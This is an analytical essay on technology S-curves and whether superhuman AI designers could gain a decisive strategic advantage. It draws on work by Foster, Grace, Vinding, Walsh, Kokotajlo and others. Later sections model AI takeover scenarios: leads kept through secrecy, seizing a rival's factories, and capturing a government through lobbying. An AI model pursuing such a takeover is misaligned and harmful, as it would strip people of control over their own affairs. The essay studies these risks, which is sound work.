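# Would superhuman designers shorten technology S-curves or only move faster along them?

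## What S-curves are and what the question asks

An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the cumulative effort put into improving it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a limit. The management consultant Richard Foster brought the idea to company strategists in the 1980s, mainly in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). They used it to judge when an established product had little room left to improve and when a rival with a different product was about to overtake it.

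The same curve now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Suppose one or more AI systems could design technology better or faster than the best human teams with their tools. This superhuman designer might gain little if the technologies that matter are already near the top of their curves, but it might gain a great deal if they aren't, or if reaching the top early is enough.

The answer bears on whether an AI could take control of the world through better engineering. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes one camp that expects the first actor with a sufficiently advanced AI to develop weapons and defences no rival can match, and another that expects AI to do much of humanity's work without giving anyone that kind of superiority. The first camp calls this superiority a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick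 Bostrom defines as an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to achieve complete world domination (quoted in Sotala (2018), *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). The standard is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out.

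### The curve and its formula

Foster's horizontal axis is effort, though it is easily mistaken for time. Asthana (1995) explains in *Jumping the technology s-curve* that the curve tracks a technology against research and development effort, and that time can stand in for effort only where effort is constant. Analysts have drawn such curves for computer processors, jet engines, fertilizers and incandescent lamps, measuring effort in researcher-years, laboratory-years or money.

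One example is phthalic anhydride, a building block for paint thickeners and soft plastics that manufacturers made from naphthalene for decades. According to Murray (2008), *Managing Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, a set of lecture notes from MIT's business school, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms put some 100 person-years into a more efficient process between 1940 and 1958, and performance improved steadily. Another 70 person-years between 1958 and 1972 brought very little improvement, and progress eventually stopped. Progress slowed because the naphthalene process had little room left for improvement, not because chemists lost interest, as yearly effort hardly changed between the two periods (about 5.6 person-years a year in the first and 5 in the second).

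In Murray's explanation of the S shape, progress is slow at first because researchers are still building up basic knowledge and most of what they try fails. It speeds up once they settle on an overall architecture, which leaves them with narrower and better-defined problems. It slows again when they run into limits that follow from the broad technical choices they made at the start.

A standard way to write the curve is the logistic function:

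P(E) = L / (1 + e^(-k(E - E0)))

P is performance, E is cumulative effort, and L is the limit towards which the curve flattens. E0 is the effort at which performance reaches half of L and the curve is steepest. The constant k sets how quickly effort turns into progress, so a larger k means less effort between the bottom of the curve and the top. The letter e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

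Solving for E gives the effort needed to reach a given P, E = E0 + (1/k) ln(P/(L - P)). The logarithm is -2.197 at 10% of the limit and ln 9, or 2.197, at 90%, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k units of effort. With k = 0.22, that is 20 units, or 20 years for a field that spends one unit a year.

Near the top of the curve in the same field, going from 90% to 99% of the limit takes another 11 years and improves performance by only a tenth. Headroom is the factor by which performance could still improve before it reaches a stated limit. At 90% of L, the headroom is 1.11.

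The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis challenged the idea of a single S-curve in a 2005 paper, which found that technologies tend to improve in spurts, with long periods of no improvement in between. Gas-discharge lighting did not improve for many years and fell behind arc discharge, which got better every few years. Then, after almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in front. An observer in year 15 would probably have mistaken the plateau for the top of the curve. But Sood and Tellis describe this history in calendar years, and a plateau in years may only mean that nobody was working very hard on the lamps.

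Computer disk drives departed from the S-curve in a different way. Murray cites a 1992 study by Clayton Christensen, which found that the amount of data manufacturers could fit on a given area of disk rose by an average of 34% a year from 1970 to 1989, so steadily that the plot against time had no S shape. When Christensen plotted it against engineering effort instead, the return on each unit of effort was still rising. The choice of vertical axis matters too. For machines that print circuits onto chips, one could plot either speed or yield. Murray advises students to treat the curve as a tool for starting a discussion and not as "scientific reality". That seems right, and it applies even more to the logistic formula, which is good for distinguishing the possibilities but much less useful for forecasting any particular technology.

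### Four things a better designer could do

The most convenient unit of effort for a question about designers is the design cycle, one round of designing, building, testing and learning from the result. A superhuman designer could then improve on human engineers in four ways, which people often conflate when arguing about AI.

1. **Spend effort faster.** The designer gets through more design cycles per year. The curve keeps its shape and its length, and the technology simply moves along it sooner.
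2. **Learn more from each cycle.** The designer picks better experiments, or draws more from their results, and so needs fewer cycles to get from the bottom to the top. This makes the curve itself shorter.
3. **Jump to another curve.** The designer drops the working principle on which a family of designs rests (its paradigm) and takes up a different one with a higher limit.
4. **Use the same technology differently.** No component gets any better, but the designer combines or deploys the components in a way that achieves more.

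Chemists who made phthalic anhydride from naphthalene could jump to an S-curve with a higher limit by switching to orthoxylene. A pound of naphthalene yields about 1.2 pounds of phthalic anhydride, while a pound of orthoxylene yields 1.4. That was a large difference in an industry where margins were often 10 to 15%. But orthoxylene cost too much until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining made it plentiful. So a curve with a higher limit can exist for years before moving to it is profitable, and the change that makes it profitable may happen in another industry.

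Disk drives illustrate the difference between new parts and new uses of old ones. In Murray's account, IBM got much of its improvement by moving to new component technologies. Hewlett-Packard got more out of the components it already had. When the industry went from 14-inch drives to 8-inch and then 5.25-inch ones, the change was in how the components fitted together.

Spending effort faster and learning more from each cycle are different abilities, but they look identical when progress is plotted against time. If a designer runs r cycles a year, effort after t years is rt, and performance is L / (1 + e^(-k(rt - E0))). Doubling the pace changes rt to 2rt, so the exponent becomes -k(2rt - E0). If the designer instead keeps the same pace but learns twice as much from every cycle, the whole curve fits into half the effort, so k doubles and E0 halves. The exponent is then -2k(rt - E0/2), which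 also equals -k(2rt - E0).

The field that needed 20 years to go from 10% to 90% could do it in 10 in either of two ways. One laboratory could hire twice as many engineers and run two cycles a year instead of one. Another could keep its staff and find a way to need only half as many cycles. An outsider with a chart of performance by year could not tell the two laboratories apart, but their records would show 20 cycles at the first and 10 at the second.

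The difference matters when something other than thinking slows the cycle. If a fatigue test on an engine part takes six months, a designer who thinks a thousand times faster still waits six months for the result, but one who can skip half the tests saves half the waiting. When AI speeds up a field, the cause may be a larger budget rather than a shorter curve.

### Paradigm limits and physical ceilings

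Nothing in the list above raises a physical ceiling, which is the best performance that the laws of nature allow for a stated task and measure, whatever the design. What a jump can raise is the paradigm limit, the best performance possible within one working principle. The L in the formula is normally a paradigm limit, and it may lie far below the physical ceiling. People who say that a technology is "near its limit" often leave open which of the two they mean. (They may also have the limit wrong, which is a separate problem.)

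The difference between the two is unusually easy to see in solar cells, because physicists have calculated both. An ordinary cell has a single junction, a boundary between two differently treated regions of semiconductor. The semiconductor has a band gap, the minimum energy that a particle of light must carry to free an electron. A particle with less energy frees no electron, and one with more frees an electron but loses the surplus as heat. A narrow band gap therefore lets the cell use more of the sunlight but get less energy from each particle, and a wide one does the reverse. Any material that absorbs light must also emit some, so the cell loses part of the energy that way too.

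In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser combined these losses and found that a single-junction cell could turn at most about 30% of sunlight into electricity. Later calculations, with the measured spectrum of sunlight and the best possible band gap, raised the Shockley–Queisser limit to 33.7%. Silicon's limit is about 29.4%, because its band gap is slightly unfavourable and it has an additional loss, in which a freed electron passes its energy to another electron when it recombines.

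Manufacturers have come very close to that. Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, reported the current silicon record of 28.29% in September. The records before it were 27.81%, 27.9% and 28.1% (pv magazine, *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*, 2026). Gains should be this small near the top of an S-curve. Changing the material does not help much while the cell still has one junction. The best cell made from perovskite, a newer class of crystal, has reached 28.0%, and only on a sample of 0.05 square centimetres.

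Stacking two junctions helps because the upper layer, which has a wide gap, absorbs the high-energy light, and the lower layer absorbs much of what passes through. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Longi presented a cell with perovskite on top of silicon that converts 35.5% of sunlight, according to pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells* (2026). Its competitor JinkoSolar reports 35.24% for a similar cell. Both are above 33.7%, but this doesn't refute Shockley and Queisser, because their calculation was for cells with one junction and these have two.

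The limit for the two-layer design is around 43%, and more layers raise it further. The table compares the silicon record with each of these limits for unconcentrated sunlight.

| Design | Limit | Headroom above the 28.29% silicon cell |
|---|---|---|
| One silicon junction | 29.4% | 1.04 |
| One junction, best band gap | 33.7% | 1.19 |
| Perovskite on silicon, two junctions | about 43% | 1.5 |
| Unlimited number of junctions | 68.7% | 2.4 |

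How much room for improvement remains depends on whether the question is about silicon cells or solar panels in general. Silicon cells have 4% left to gain. Panels could produce 2.4 times as much electricity from the same sunshine, but engineers would have to give up the single-junction cell.

The limits also depend on operating conditions. Concentrating sunlight with mirrors or lenses raises them, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation* (2017) gives limits at maximum concentration of 40.7% for a single junction and 86.8% for an unlimited stack. A four-junction cell under concentrated light had reached 47.6% by 2022.

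Above all of these lies the Landsberg limit, which applies to any device that draws work from sunlight, solar cell or not. If Ts is the temperature of the sun and Ta that of the surroundings, the limit is

1 - (4/3)(Ta/Ts) + (1/3)(Ta/Ts)^4

With the sun at about 6,000 kelvin and the surroundings at 300, the ratio is 0.05 and the result is 93.3%. *Heat meets light on the nanoscale* (2016) compares this with the slightly higher 95% that an ideal heat engine could reach between the same two temperatures. The figure for sunlight is lower because radiation carries more entropy per unit of energy than ordinary heat does, and the device has to get rid of that entropy. For concentrated sunlight, 93.3% is the physical limit, so the efficiency of the 47.6% cell could rise at most by a factor of just under 2.

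The 86.8% figure is also a paradigm limit rather than a law of nature, though a much broader one than Shockley and Queisser's. It applies to any *reciprocal* device, meaning one that sends light back out along the same paths by which it takes light in. Nearly all solar cells are reciprocal, but a device could in principle pass light in one direction only. *Photonic Maxwells demon as an energy resource* (2026) gives the efficiencies for an idealised chain of such one-way stages: 85.4% with one stage, 90.0% with two, and approaching 93.3% as the number grows. These calculations assume perfect components and are a long way from a product.

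## The case that physical ceilings cap any designer

Silicon solar cells are so close to their limit that they leave a designer very little to do, and a brilliant engineer faces the same limit as a mediocre one. If the technologies that give power are mostly in this position, a superhuman designer would arrive to find the work nearly finished. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

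1. Many of the technologies that matter for power are mature.
2. Mature technologies are near their physical ceilings.
3. No intelligence can pass a physical ceiling.
4. So superior design adds little power.

Premise 3 follows from what "physical ceiling" means. An electric motor can't deliver more energy than it takes in, whoever designs it. Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Checking them would require deciding which technologies matter for power, choosing a measure for each, and comparing the best existing machine with the best possible one.

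That comparison requires a known limit, and Asimov Press' *Limit Thinking* points out that nobody can calculate a limit without specifying exactly what they are measuring and in what units. James Watt's steam engine was about 2.5% efficient, against 0.5% for Thomas Newcomen's earlier one. Neither inventor could have known how much more improvement was possible, because nobody had yet asked how efficient an engine could be in principle. Watt's contemporaries could easily have assumed that his fivefold improvement had reached the limit.

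Engineers can now calculate many of these limits, but premise 2 still conflates paradigm limits with physical ceilings. A flat S-curve is evidence that engineers have nearly exhausted one working principle, as they have with silicon cells, but it is much weaker evidence about where the physical ceiling lies.

Diminishing returns to research are not good evidence of a nearby ceiling either. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), gives examples of how steeply returns can fall. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Yet the number of transistors on the best chips grew more than 30-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, because companies kept increasing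 their research effort. The early decline in productivity was therefore not a sign that chips were close to their limit.

These examples do support Thorstad's claim that the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher. Someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first, so even a better angler who arrives later finds only the difficult ones. A superhuman designer would likewise inherit fields in which humans have already made the easy discoveries. Thorstad grants that this may not be much of an obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but it is an obstacle to going many orders of magnitude beyond it.

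### Efficient motors and economic growth

The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many technologies can't become orders of magnitude more efficient, and that many can improve only marginally, because they "have reached the ceiling of hard physical limits". He cites electric pumps and motors, which tend to be about 90% efficient, and the best solar panels, which are above 40%.

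A motor with 90% efficiency turns 100 units of electrical energy into 90 units of motion. A perfect motor would deliver 100 units, or 1.11 times as much. A tenfold improvement would require 900 units from the same 100, which conservation of energy forbids. For a solar panel with 40% efficiency, even complete conversion would be only 2.5 times better. Vinding is therefore right that neither can improve by orders of magnitude, although a factor of 2.5 would be a substantial gain.

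The figure of 1.11 covers only output per unit of electricity, and the same motor may have much more room to improve on other measures. Suppose overheating is the only limit on how hard engineers can run a motor, and its cooling system can remove one kilowatt of heat. At 90% efficiency, the motor can take in ten kilowatts and deliver nine. At 99%, it can take in a hundred and deliver ninety-nine, which is eleven times as much output for a tenth more efficiency. Real motors reach other limits well before that, such as the strength of their materials. But a machine can be close to its ceiling in efficiency but not in power per kilogram, and power per kilogram may matter more for a drone or a robot.

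Vinding doubts that there will be a growth explosion, meaning economic growth at rates orders of magnitude higher than today's. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested, for example, that the world economy could go from doubling every 15 years to doubling about every 15 days. Efficiency ceilings are one of Vinding's five reasons for doubt, along with economists' forecasts, slower scientific progress, the end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), and slower growth in supercomputer performance. The 11% gain from perfecting motors can happen only once, and it is tiny compared with the growth in Hanson's scenario. An economy growing at 3% a year grows by that much in three and a half years.

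Even as an argument about growth, this leaves out the possibility of building more machines of the same quality. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. Such an economy could grow by building more solar cells without improving them. Vinding would probably answer that building so many machines is the hard part, having argued elsewhere that with a million times as many software designers, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks.

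Vinding also cites limits on quantity. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century, solar panels would have to cover all of Earth's land within 350 years. After 1,350 years, people would be using the sun's entire output. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that the maximum computing power of a kilogram of matter is some forty orders of magnitude beyond that of an existing computer. If computing power doubled every two years, it would reach that limit in about 250 years.

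These calculations are good evidence that present growth rates can't last for thousands of years. The limits they estimate still leave enormous room for growth. The sun's output is roughly 20 trillion times the power humanity uses now, so these limits offer little reassurance to anyone worried about an AI takeover this century.

Vinding's argument concerns growth in the whole economy, while takeover depends on one party's strength relative to everyone else's. An AI could seize control of a stagnant economy, and a booming economy could leave power as widely spread as before. To use the argument against takeover, a sceptic therefore needs two more premises. The first is that taking over would require machines far better than the human ones in the same mature technologies. The second is that the AI couldn't make up for lacking such machines in some other way, such as having more machines, getting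 them sooner or using a technology that humans don't have.

### Tasks with little room and tasks with much

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks the same question about tasks instead of machines. An AI can vastly surpass humans at a task only if there is ample room to improve on what humans achieve with their current tools. Some tasks leave almost none, and Grace distinguishes three ways this can happen.

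In some tasks, people may already know what the best performance looks like and come close to it. No machine can win at tic-tac-toe more often than a careful human, or solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably, and Grace puts extracting the energy from fuel in the same group. In other tasks, people may already be getting most of the value. A fork with a handle and some prongs is perhaps 95% as good as a fork can be, so a designer who works twice as fast still can't make one twice as valuable. In still others, further improvement may quickly become intractable. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, and Grace doubts that an AI could predict much further ahead than humans do.

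A task can be too simple for more intelligence to help, as tic-tac-toe is, or too complicated, as weather forecasting may be. The intractable tasks are easy to overlook because they seem to be the ones where more intelligence would help most.

Grace then lists four kinds of task that probably have a lot of headroom:

- **Contests.** What counts is being better than the opponent, so further improvement keeps its value for as long as the opponent keeps competing.
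- **Tasks where speed is worth having and thinking sets the pace.** If finishing in half the time is twice as good, a faster thinker gains in proportion.
- **Tasks where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far above anything yet seen.** Chess may be one, if a perfect player would have a rating much higher than that of any existing player.
- **Tasks that humans do by very inefficient methods.** People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. Grace also suspects that people often borrow mental machinery meant for something else, and admits to thinking about macroeconomics with intuitions about water.

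Grace, who set out this argument most carefully, guesses that there is "a lot" of headroom and so does not expect the argument to succeed. Grace calls the question open, and no calculation supports the guess.

The entry on contests poses the biggest problem for arguments that use physical ceilings to cast doubt on AI takeover, because a takeover is a contest. Grace points out that headroom is ambiguous here, since an AI may be able to beat humans at a zero-sum game without getting more out of it than humans ever did. Such a win might not produce economic growth, but the humans would still lose. The fork and the motor are different because people value them for what they do, not for outperforming someone else's.

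Grace also describes what the world would look like if headroom turned out to be small. Better advertising soon meets better resistance to advertising, and superb artificial prosecutors face superb artificial defence lawyers. Companies make somewhat better decisions, but most products were already close to as good as they could be. Science speeds up briefly, until researchers have made the newly easy discoveries, and after that it is very fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine. The list is helpful because much of it is observable. But the argument has moved far from physics, since the stalemates in law and advertising depend on both sides having AI of similar quality, not on laws of nature.

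### Limits on intelligence itself

A limit on what anyone can build is separate from a limit on how intelligent anything can be. The perfect motor is 1.11 times better than today's even if intelligence has no upper bound. If no mind could be much better than the best human minds, an AI might fail to reach the ceilings even of technologies with plenty of room to improve. Critics of AI forecasts often cite both limits together, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

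In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) applies this argument to intelligence. He expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then run away exponentially. One reason is that a thinking machine will have to work within the universe's fundamental limits. Nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and nobody can predict with certainty when a radioactive atom will decay. Complex systems may also have limits that aren't part of any basic law. Among primates, brain size correlates with the size of social groups, which suggests that a human can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit.

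Walsh concedes that humans may be nowhere near the limit on intelligence, and that the physical limits on an electronic mind are probably much higher than those on a brain, but sees little reason to think the limit must be far above us. The argument therefore doesn't establish where the limit is.

The reply by another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, is that the limits certainly exist but may be too far away to matter in practice. An AI could improve enormously without ever coming close to them. (The same reply also suggests that the constants of physics might be changing over time, which is a good deal less persuasive.)

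The two also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh imagines an AI that improves itself again and again, with each improvement half as large as the one before. If the first adds a half, the total after any number of rounds is less than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which never gets past 2, so the AI improves forever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose terms also keep shrinking but whose sum grows without limit. He is right, but the sum grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to get past 10 and more than 270 million to get past 20. Neither series comes from data about AI, but together they show that diminishing returns can mean a hard ceiling or no ceiling at all, and that even without a ceiling, progress can be too slow to help anyone who needs results soon.

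Authors who take an intelligence explosion seriously also expect it to level off. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes that explosive growth in AI could easily turn out to be the beginning of an S-curve. But if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a model of explosive growth could still accurately describe most of the growth before it. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* likewise expects progress in software, chip technology and chip production to plateau eventually, and focuses on how far away those plateaus are. Both sides accept that intelligence has some limit, so the existence of a limit does little to support either position.

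The more ambitious sceptics of 2025 and 2026 have therefore tried to locate the limit. In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet suggested that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an optimum, so that improving it is less like building a taller tower than like "making the ball rounder". The economist Noah Smith quotes this in an essay that Asia Times republished. Chollet thinks smart humans are already near the optimum, though not quite at it, which leaves little room for improvement. He accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of those through their tools.

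In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable version of this argument. They argue that many real-world tasks have a high irreducible error, which remains however good the forecaster is because the events are partly random. They think human performance is already close to that limit in many areas. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

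AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the best humans have already reached that limit. In 1980, it argues, the same reasoning would have put the limit at the accuracy of professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock found a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and later the forecasting platform Metaculus found better ways of combining many people's predictions. This history is a good reason to doubt claims that the current record is the limit, but it doesn't show how much further forecasters can improve. AI Futures Project also grants that forecasting is more plausibly near its maximum than, say, energy generation.

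Mathematics has room for performance above the human level. Asia Times reports that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which is about tasks that involve randomness, because a proof involves none. Designing machines is partly like proving theorems and partly like predicting elections. Engineers can calculate the strength of a beam from equations, but finding out how an alloy ages inside a particular engine may take years of measurement.

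*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns because reliable information is limited, and getting more of it takes sensors, robots, microscopes and people to use them. Computation alone is therefore unlikely to bring an AI close to omniscience. This seems right, but it limits how quickly a designer can learn and doesn't show a limit on how good the finished design can be.

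A cap on individual intelligence also wouldn't cap what AI could do. Smith argues in the Asia Times essay that even if no AI ever becomes much cleverer than a person, companies can run as many copies as they have chips for, and AI can absorb data that no person could keep track of. His example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small techniques spread among many employees. An AI with sensors throughout a factory might discover techniques like these without being a genius, but perfect smoothness would still limit how much it could improve the mirrors.

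### A bound on better machines

The argument about machines is therefore stronger, because physicists can calculate some of the ceilings, whereas nobody can calculate the limit of intelligence. Its weakness is that there is little evidence for premises 1 and 2. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be for them to develop. Binder's solar system analysis was the only public one it could think of that examined this difficulty with explicit assumptions about AI. The sceptics' case has the same gap. A list of efficient motors and pumps is a start, but nobody chose its entries by asking which technologies would decide a struggle for control.

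If all the premises hold and humans have reached a fraction f of a technology's ceiling, no designer can beat them by more than a factor of 1/f on the same measure with the same inputs. At 90% of the ceiling, the largest possible advantage is a factor of about 1.11, and at 50% it is a factor of 2.

That would rule out one familiar takeover story, in which an AI with few resources overcomes the rest of the world by building much better versions of the machines everyone already has. If the AI controls 1% of the world's machines, its opponents control the other 99%, and performance simply adds up, its machines would have to be 99 times better than theirs to match them. If a physical ceiling limits its machines to 1.11 times the performance of theirs, it has the equivalent of about 1.1%.

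But premise 1 applies to many technologies, not all. Where humans have reached only a tenth of the ceiling, the same formula allows a superhuman designer up to a tenfold advantage for as long as humans stay at that level.

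## The case that reaching the ceiling first is enough

How long humans would stay at that lower level depends on how far they are behind the superhuman designer. Two rivals with the same physical ceiling are equal once both have reached it, but until then the one further along the curve has better machines. If that advantage is large and lasts long enough to win a war, it doesn't matter that the loser would have caught up eventually.

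### Two rivals on one curve

Suppose two rivals climb the same logistic curve at the same pace, and one is behind by a lag of τ years. (The follower's lag and the leader's lead are the same number.) If each spends one unit of effort a year, years can replace effort in the logistic formula, and the follower's performance at time t is what the leader's was at time t - τ. The gap between them is small near the bottom of the curve and small again near the top. It is largest when the leader is as far above the halfway point as the follower is below it, and it then equals

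L × tanh(kτ/4)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows.

In the field described earlier, k was 0.22 and the climb from 10% to 90% of the limit took 20 years. With a lag of five years, kτ/4 is 0.275, and the largest gap is 27% of the ceiling. At that point the leader is at 63% and the follower at 37%, so the leader's machines are 1.7 times as good. If AI makes progress ten times faster, k rises to 2.2, and the largest gap then depends on how the lag changes.

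| Pace of progress | Lag | Largest gap, as a share of the ceiling | How many times better the leader's machines are at that moment | Time during which the gap exceeds 10% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 years | 27% | 1.7 | 20 years |
| Ten times faster | 6 months | 27% | 1.7 | 2 years |
| Ten times faster | 1 year | 50% | 3 | 2.9 years |
| Ten times faster | 5 years | 99% | 245 | 7 years |

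The size of the gap depends only on the growth rate k times the follower's lag τ. If progress speeds up tenfold and the lag shrinks tenfold too, the leader has the same advantage as before for a tenth as long. If the lag stays at five years, the leader reaches 90% of the ceiling three years before the follower reaches 10%.

These figures assume that both rivals start near the bottom. If both are already at 90% of the ceiling, as with electric motors, the gap can never exceed 10% of the ceiling, however long the lag. Being first therefore helps only with technologies that still have room to improve. The leader also has to use the advantage before it disappears, for example by seizing the follower's factories, and an advantage that lasts two years is too short if the war takes three years to win.

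The table also assumes that AI speeds up both rivals equally. If only one of them gets the faster pace, it doesn't need a head start. If both start at 10% of the ceiling and one moves ten times faster, it leads by 81% of the ceiling after about three years. So the argument for being first depends on whether lags shrink as progress speeds up and whether everyone gets the speed-up.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

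The best-known case that a short lead could be enough is *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that future, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over the world. By contrast, people often took Christiano's prediction to mean that no single group could dominate, because many groups would advance together and copy one another.

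Kokotajlo estimated that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the whole world of 1910. A 30-year lead would therefore have been decisive. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years covers the same amount of progress, and leads that short are already fairly common in technology.

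But nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs got it out anyway. Kokotajlo argued that an AI project would do better because single companies leak far less than whole economies, and a company would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He also argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times more common, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly.

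Kokotajlo added a simple model in which every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets makes the fastest progress, so its stock of secrets grows faster than anyone else's. It can pull ahead of each rival without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew the claim that a project could probably keep such a lead for several years. Kokotajlo had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. In the model, the lead in ideas grows, but the historical argument was about the lead in time, which can shrink while the lead in ideas grows.

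Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 50 ideas a year. The rival needs two years to catch up to where the leader is now. If new public discoveries make everyone's progress ten times faster, the rival gains 500 ideas a year and needs only about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public discoveries, those discoveries act like a strong tailwind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

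In the logistic model, complete secrecy keeps the lag at five years and produces the 99% gap. If almost all progress is shared, the leader stays roughly the same number of ideas ahead, the lag falls to six months and the gap is 27% again. Kokotajlo had correctly reduced the lead a conqueror needs but had forgotten that its actual lead would shrink too. A project that is three years ahead today has a tenth of the 30-year lead it needs. If shared progress becomes ten times faster, the project needs a three-year lead but has only about 0.3 years, which is still a tenth.

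Kokotajlo still holds two of the controversial claims, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during such a period and that leads of this length are common today. But it no longer follows that the leader would keep such a lead, because that would require it to produce a large share of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share. The review also quotes Christiano agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Christiano had doubts about smaller groups such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and activism, with AI's help.

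In the discussion below the review, a reader suggested that leaks and theft might not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to accumulate. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He concluded that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid progress. That claim is much weaker than the original, and it seems about right.

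### What keeps a lead and what closes it

Spying doesn't close a gap immediately. As Kokotajlo points out, the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The United States didn't gain control of the Soviet Union in those four years, even though few technologies have ever given one country such an advantage. It never tried to conquer the Soviet Union, so nobody knows whether it could have. But it had only a few bombs at first, and a design is of limited use until a country has built enough of the weapons.

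Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 is a better example of a technological lead helping to decide a conflict. Prussian soldiers had breech-loading rifles, which they could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as the Austrians' muzzle-loaders, and Prussia won in seven weeks. Austria knew about the rifle, which Prussia had adopted in 1841, and had fought alongside Prussia in Denmark only two years before the war, but it hadn't rearmed. In 1870 the French had the better rifle but lost to Prussia, partly because Prussia had better artillery.

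Manufacturing time can matter as much as design time. Suppose an army takes two years to build a full arsenal of a new weapon. With a five-year lead in design, it can finish before its rival starts. With a six-month lead and equally good factories on both sides, the rival is never more than six months of production behind, or a quarter of the arsenal. The logistic model gives a 27% gap in performance in both cases, but the leader is much worse off in the second. If AI speeds up design and leaves factories as slow as they are now, shorter leads will be worth less than the model implies, unless the weapon is so powerful that the first few are enough.

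Software is different because anyone with the files can copy it almost immediately, though they may lack the computing power to run it. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether AI companies with about a tenth of their rivals' computing power could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training their own models on the output of the leaders' models (loosely called distillation). Only inventing better methods could put them in front. But testing new methods also takes a lot of computing power, and richer companies can pay more for talented researchers.

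Copying can be fast. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months. But even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep advancing meanwhile. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

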